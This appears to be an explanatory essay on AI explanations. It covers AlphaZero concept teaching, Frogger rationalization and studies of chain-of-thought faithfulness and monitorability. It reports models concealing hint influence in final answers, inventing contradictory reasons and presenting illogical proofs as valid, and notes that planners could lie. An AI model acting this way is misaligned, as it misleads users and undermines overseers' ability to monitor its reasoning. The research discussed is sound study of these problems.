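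AlphaZero is a Google DeepMind program that learned chess by playing against itself and far outplays people. McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues found many human chess concepts in its neural network, although it was not trained on human games (*Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero*, 2022). Schut, Tomašev and colleagues looked for concepts in AlphaZero that people lack and tried to teach them to four grandmasters, all current or former world champions (*Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, 2025).

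When AlphaZero chooses a move, it compares many possible continuations. Schut and colleagues took continuations that it preferred and worse ones that it rejected, and recorded the network's activity at each position. They searched for a pattern of activity that involved as few parts of the network as possible and was consistently stronger, or consistently weaker, in the preferred continuation than in the rejected one. One such pattern might track how active White's pieces are.

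To find out which patterns were worth teaching, Schut and colleagues trained an earlier version of AlphaZero on positions that exemplified each one and tested it on new positions. They needed a version that seldom chose the same moves as the final program in such positions. This stage eliminated 97.6% of the patterns. They then kept only those that they could reconstruct more accurately from the network's activity in AlphaZero's games than from its activity in human games, which eliminated 27.1% of the rest.

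Each grandmaster received a different set of three or four concepts. They first solved about four puzzles for each concept, then studied the same puzzles with AlphaZero's preferred continuations, and finally tried new puzzles. Nobody told them which concept a puzzle illustrated. The table shows how often they found AlphaZero's move.

| Grandmaster | Before the lesson | After the lesson |
|---|---|---|
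| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

Together, the four players went from 13 of 52 puzzles to 24 of 51. Scores rose on eight of the 13 concepts, stayed level on three and fell on two.

In one puzzle, the grandmaster moved a bishop to e3, a natural developing move. AlphaZero moved it to g5, provoked Black into advancing a pawn to attack it, and only then retreated to e3. The detour weakened the defences around Black's king, though it looks pointless because the bishop ends up where the grandmaster put it. That weakness let White sacrifice its queen a few moves later and gain an advantage. Without it, the sacrifice would have lost the game. A player who studied this concept went from solving none of four puzzles to solving two.

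Schut and colleagues acknowledge that their study, with only four players, is a proof of concept. Some puzzles may have been easier than others, and the lesson may simply have encouraged the players to look for strange moves. The researchers think the second explanation is less likely because these players routinely look for such moves. A comparison group of players who studied unrelated AlphaZero positions would have helped to test it. The researchers did run that comparison on the student programs, which learned more from positions that shared a concept than from random ones.

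The grandmasters also learned without verbal explanations. They saw the moves AlphaZero would play next and worked out the point of them for themselves. Schut and colleagues describe some of the concepts but warn that their descriptions may be incomplete.

### Reasons borrowed from people

Few people who meet a robot have time for a course of puzzles. It is quicker to give them the explanation a person would have given in the robot's place. Upol Ehsan, Brent Harrison and colleagues call this method AI rationalization. In *Rationalization*, they applied it to Frogger, an arcade game in which the player crosses a road full of cars and a river full of floating logs.

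Ehsan and colleagues asked twelve people to think aloud as they played a game, then match their remarks to their moves, which produced 225 pairs. The researchers used the pairs to write rules that could generate many more similar remarks. They then trained a neural network designed for language translation to turn a description of a move, and of the game before and after it, into an English sentence.

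On three maps with different numbers of obstacles, the network's sentences matched the right rule 78%, 69% and 80% of the time. A program that always used the most common kind of sentence scored at most 20%. But a match showed only that the sentence suited the situation, judging by how people had talked about the game. The test didn't compare the sentences with how an agent had chosen its moves.

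In a second experiment, 53 adults watched videos of three robots fetching food packages in a disguised version of the game. The robots moved identically. The first gave the network's explanations, for example that it was stuck among boulders and had to wait for a gap. The second only announced its moves, and the third displayed numbers. Viewers found the first robot significantly more satisfying than either of the others. One viewer wrote that it "felt like a friend rather than a robot", and another wrote that its explanations helped them get into its mind.

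That second viewer was mistaken. The network never received the calculation behind a move, so it would have produced the same kind of explanation for the same move in the same situation, however the robot had chosen that move. Its explanations are post-hoc rationalizations by the definition used here. Ehsan and colleagues acknowledge that their explanations "need not accurately reflect the true decision-making process", and that people may sometimes also need more accurate ones.

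The experiment shows that people prefer an invented reason to no reason. The other two robots gave no reasons, so it doesn't show whether people prefer an invented reason to a true one. Viewers might have liked an explanation read from a BDI agent's own records just as much.

### Plausible reasons and faithful reasons

A reason is plausible if it makes sense of an action to the listener, and faithful if it describes what produced the action. The robot that detours only because of the tram-track ban could truthfully tell the customer that it expects a blockage half the time. The detour would then be the best plan in her model, which is all that model reconciliation requires, but the explanation would be unfaithful.

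Chakraborti and colleagues point out that a planner could also lie outright if its explanations didn't have to agree with its own model. A good lie would make the detour seem just as sensible to the customer as the truth would.

Language models present the same problem in a different form. They can write out their reasoning before they answer, in a text known as a chain of thought. *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2023) argues that this reasoning may not have led to the answer, even though it comes first, because the answer may have been determined before the model wrote the reasoning. To test for this, the researchers cut the reasoning short after each sentence and asked for an answer. If a model gives the same answer after two sentences as it does after 20, the other 18 probably had no effect on it.

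A model's written reasoning can be a faithful account of why it gave an answer even if the reasoning came too late to affect that answer, and reasoning that did affect the answer can still leave out something important. *Unveiling Confirmation Bias in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2025) found that ineffective reasoning and unfaithful reasoning tend to occur on different questions. Models mostly gave the same answer with and without written reasoning when they had strong beliefs about a question, but unfaithful reasoning was more common when their beliefs were weak.

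A more direct test of faithfulness is to ask a model a multiple-choice question, then ask it again with a hint, such as a remark that the user thinks the answer is C. If the model switches from A to C, researchers infer that the hint influenced the answer and check whether the written reasoning describes this influence. If a hint changes 20 of a model's answers and the reasoning describes its influence in 8 of those cases, the model's faithfulness rate is 40%.

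### What reasoning models leave out

*Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?* (2025) reported that reasoning models, which developers train to reason at length before answering, mention such hints significantly more often than other models. In *Lie to Me*, Young (2026) tested 12 reasoning models with openly available weights on 498 questions, using six kinds of hint. The hints changed the models' answers in 10,276 cases.

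The models' faithfulness rates ranged from 39.7% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. A model's family and training predicted its rate better than its size did. Hints that appealed to the user's opinion had the second-lowest rate, at 53.9%, although Young had expected models to be least open about hints that came from metadata or from hacking the grader.

A keyword search found acknowledgements of the hint in about 87.5% of the reasoning texts but only 28.6% of the final answers. Young suggests that models recognise the hint's influence and systematically suppress it in their answers. A simpler explanation is that final answers are short and leave out most of the reasoning, relevant or not. In either case, someone who reads only the final answer will usually not learn about the hint.

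These figures depend heavily on what counts as an acknowledgement. When Young classified the same 10,276 cases by three methods, the overall rates differed by up to 12.9 percentage points. For hints about the user's opinion, some methods agreed little more often than chance. Keyword searches are especially crude. *Can We Trust AI Explanations?* (2026) includes "note that" in its list of phrases that count as acknowledgement, so a model could be counted as acknowledging a hint when it writes "note that water expands when it freezes". The paper also asks models afterwards whether they noticed a hint and whether it influenced them.

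A model may clearly mention a hint in its reasoning and still misrepresent the hint's effect. For example, it could write that the user favours C, promise to ignore this, and then accept a weak argument for C that it would otherwise have rejected.

### Invented reasons for ordinary questions

Hints make it easy to tell what influenced an answer, but most questions don't contain them. In *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues (2025) looked for unfaithful reasoning in questions without hints. They gave 15 models 4,834 pairs of yes-or-no questions, such as whether one film came out later than another and whether the second came out later than the first. In each pair, the right answer was yes to one question and no to the other.

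When asked whether the Ajay River, in India, is south of the Salar de Arizaro, a salt flat in Argentina, Gemini 2.5 Flash answered no 198 times out of 200. In one case, it reasoned that India is in the northern hemisphere and Argentina in the southern. By that reasoning, the salt flat is south of the river, but when asked whether it is, the model still answered no 126 times out of 200. In one of those answers, it argued that "south of" means little when two places are on different continents. Each argument looks reasonable by itself, but the model can't have been following both.

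Arcuschin and colleagues counted a pair of questions as unfaithful only if the model did at least 50 percentage points better on one than on the other, and only if its mistakes matched a general leaning towards yes or no on that type of question. Unfaithful pairs made up 13.49% of the total for GPT-4o-mini, 0.37% for DeepSeek R1, and 0.04%, or two pairs, for Claude 3.7 Sonnet with a small allowance for reasoning. A much larger allowance raised Claude's rate slightly. On some questions that it had declined to answer for lack of information under the smaller allowance, it reasoned for longer and invented reasons to answer yes or no.

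All these models are now old, and the low rates for the reasoning models are encouraging. But this test detects invented reasons only when they lead a model to contradict itself, so a model that always answered correctly but invented all its reasons would get a perfect score.

Arcuschin and colleagues think it more likely that the models settled on their answers first and then rationalized them, but they don't claim to have proved it. Changing the order of a question might instead lead a model to recall different facts and reason from them to a different conclusion. The researchers favor rationalization partly because the models changed facts in systematic ways, such as giving the same film different release dates, which allowed the answer to stay the same. They could also partly detect a model's leaning towards yes or no in its internal activity before it had written any reasoning.

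On hard math problems, models also sometimes reached a correct answer through a plainly illogical step and presented the result as if they had proved it. When Arcuschin and colleagues showed a model the same step separately, it classified the step as illogical.

A model's written reasoning can help people spot danger even when it is incomplete. The METR investigators learned much of what they know about the attack on Hugging Face from what the agents wrote. Bowen Baker and colleagues, cited by Young, argue that written reasoning may remain highly informative for monitoring even when it is unfaithful. For monitoring, the text must reveal harmful behaviour, a property researchers call monitorability, but it need not record everything that influenced an answer. A model that leaves out key factors can lack monitorability even if what it does write is accurate. OpenAI reported in September 2026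 that its GPT-6 Astra model had reduced monitorability.

### Whether machines should meet a higher standard

The philosopher John Zerilli and colleagues argue that demands for explainable AI often set a double standard. A loan applicant can ask a bank clerk why she refused him, and she might say that his income is too low for the repayments, but nobody expects her to explain what happened in her brain. Zerilli and colleagues think that an AI system should justify its decisions in the same way, by citing what it took to be true and what it was trying to achieve. They base this on Dennett's intentional stance, and conclude that such explanations are better for most purposes than an account of the system's inner workings.

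One reply is that people also invent reasons. *Rationalization* observes that people don't always have conscious access to why they acted and, when pressed, may produce a plausible explanation on the spot. The people who came to prefer Greece after a choice they had never made are an example. If the clerk refused the loan because she disliked the applicant's accent, she may sincerely believe that she refused it because of his income.

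This fact about people partly supports Zerilli and colleagues, because it would be unfair to reject a machine for a fault that all people have. But it also makes human reason-giving a poor standard for machines to aim for. The Frogger network already produces explanations much like a person's, but these contain no information about how the agent chose its moves. A bank that adopted such a system could give every applicant it turned down a sensible but false reason for the refusal.

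An explanation can have a useful form without being true. Zerilli and colleagues are persuasive about form, since most applicants can do more with "your income is too low" than with a list of a network's internal values. But people don't accept a reason from one another just because it has the right form. If the clerk's colleagues suspect her, they can compare her decisions on applicants who have similar incomes and different accents, though they may never find enough similar cases to be sure.

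A program is much easier to check than the clerk. A tester can submit the same application a thousand times with only the address changed, then see whether the decisions and the stated reasons change with it. If changing the address turns an approval into a refusal and the letter still cites the applicant's income, the bank has given him a plausible reason instead of the real one. Asking for this evidence holds the program to the same standard as the clerk, because her colleagues would run the same test on her if they could. More is at stake with a program, since a bank can use one model for every application and any hidden bias would affect them all.
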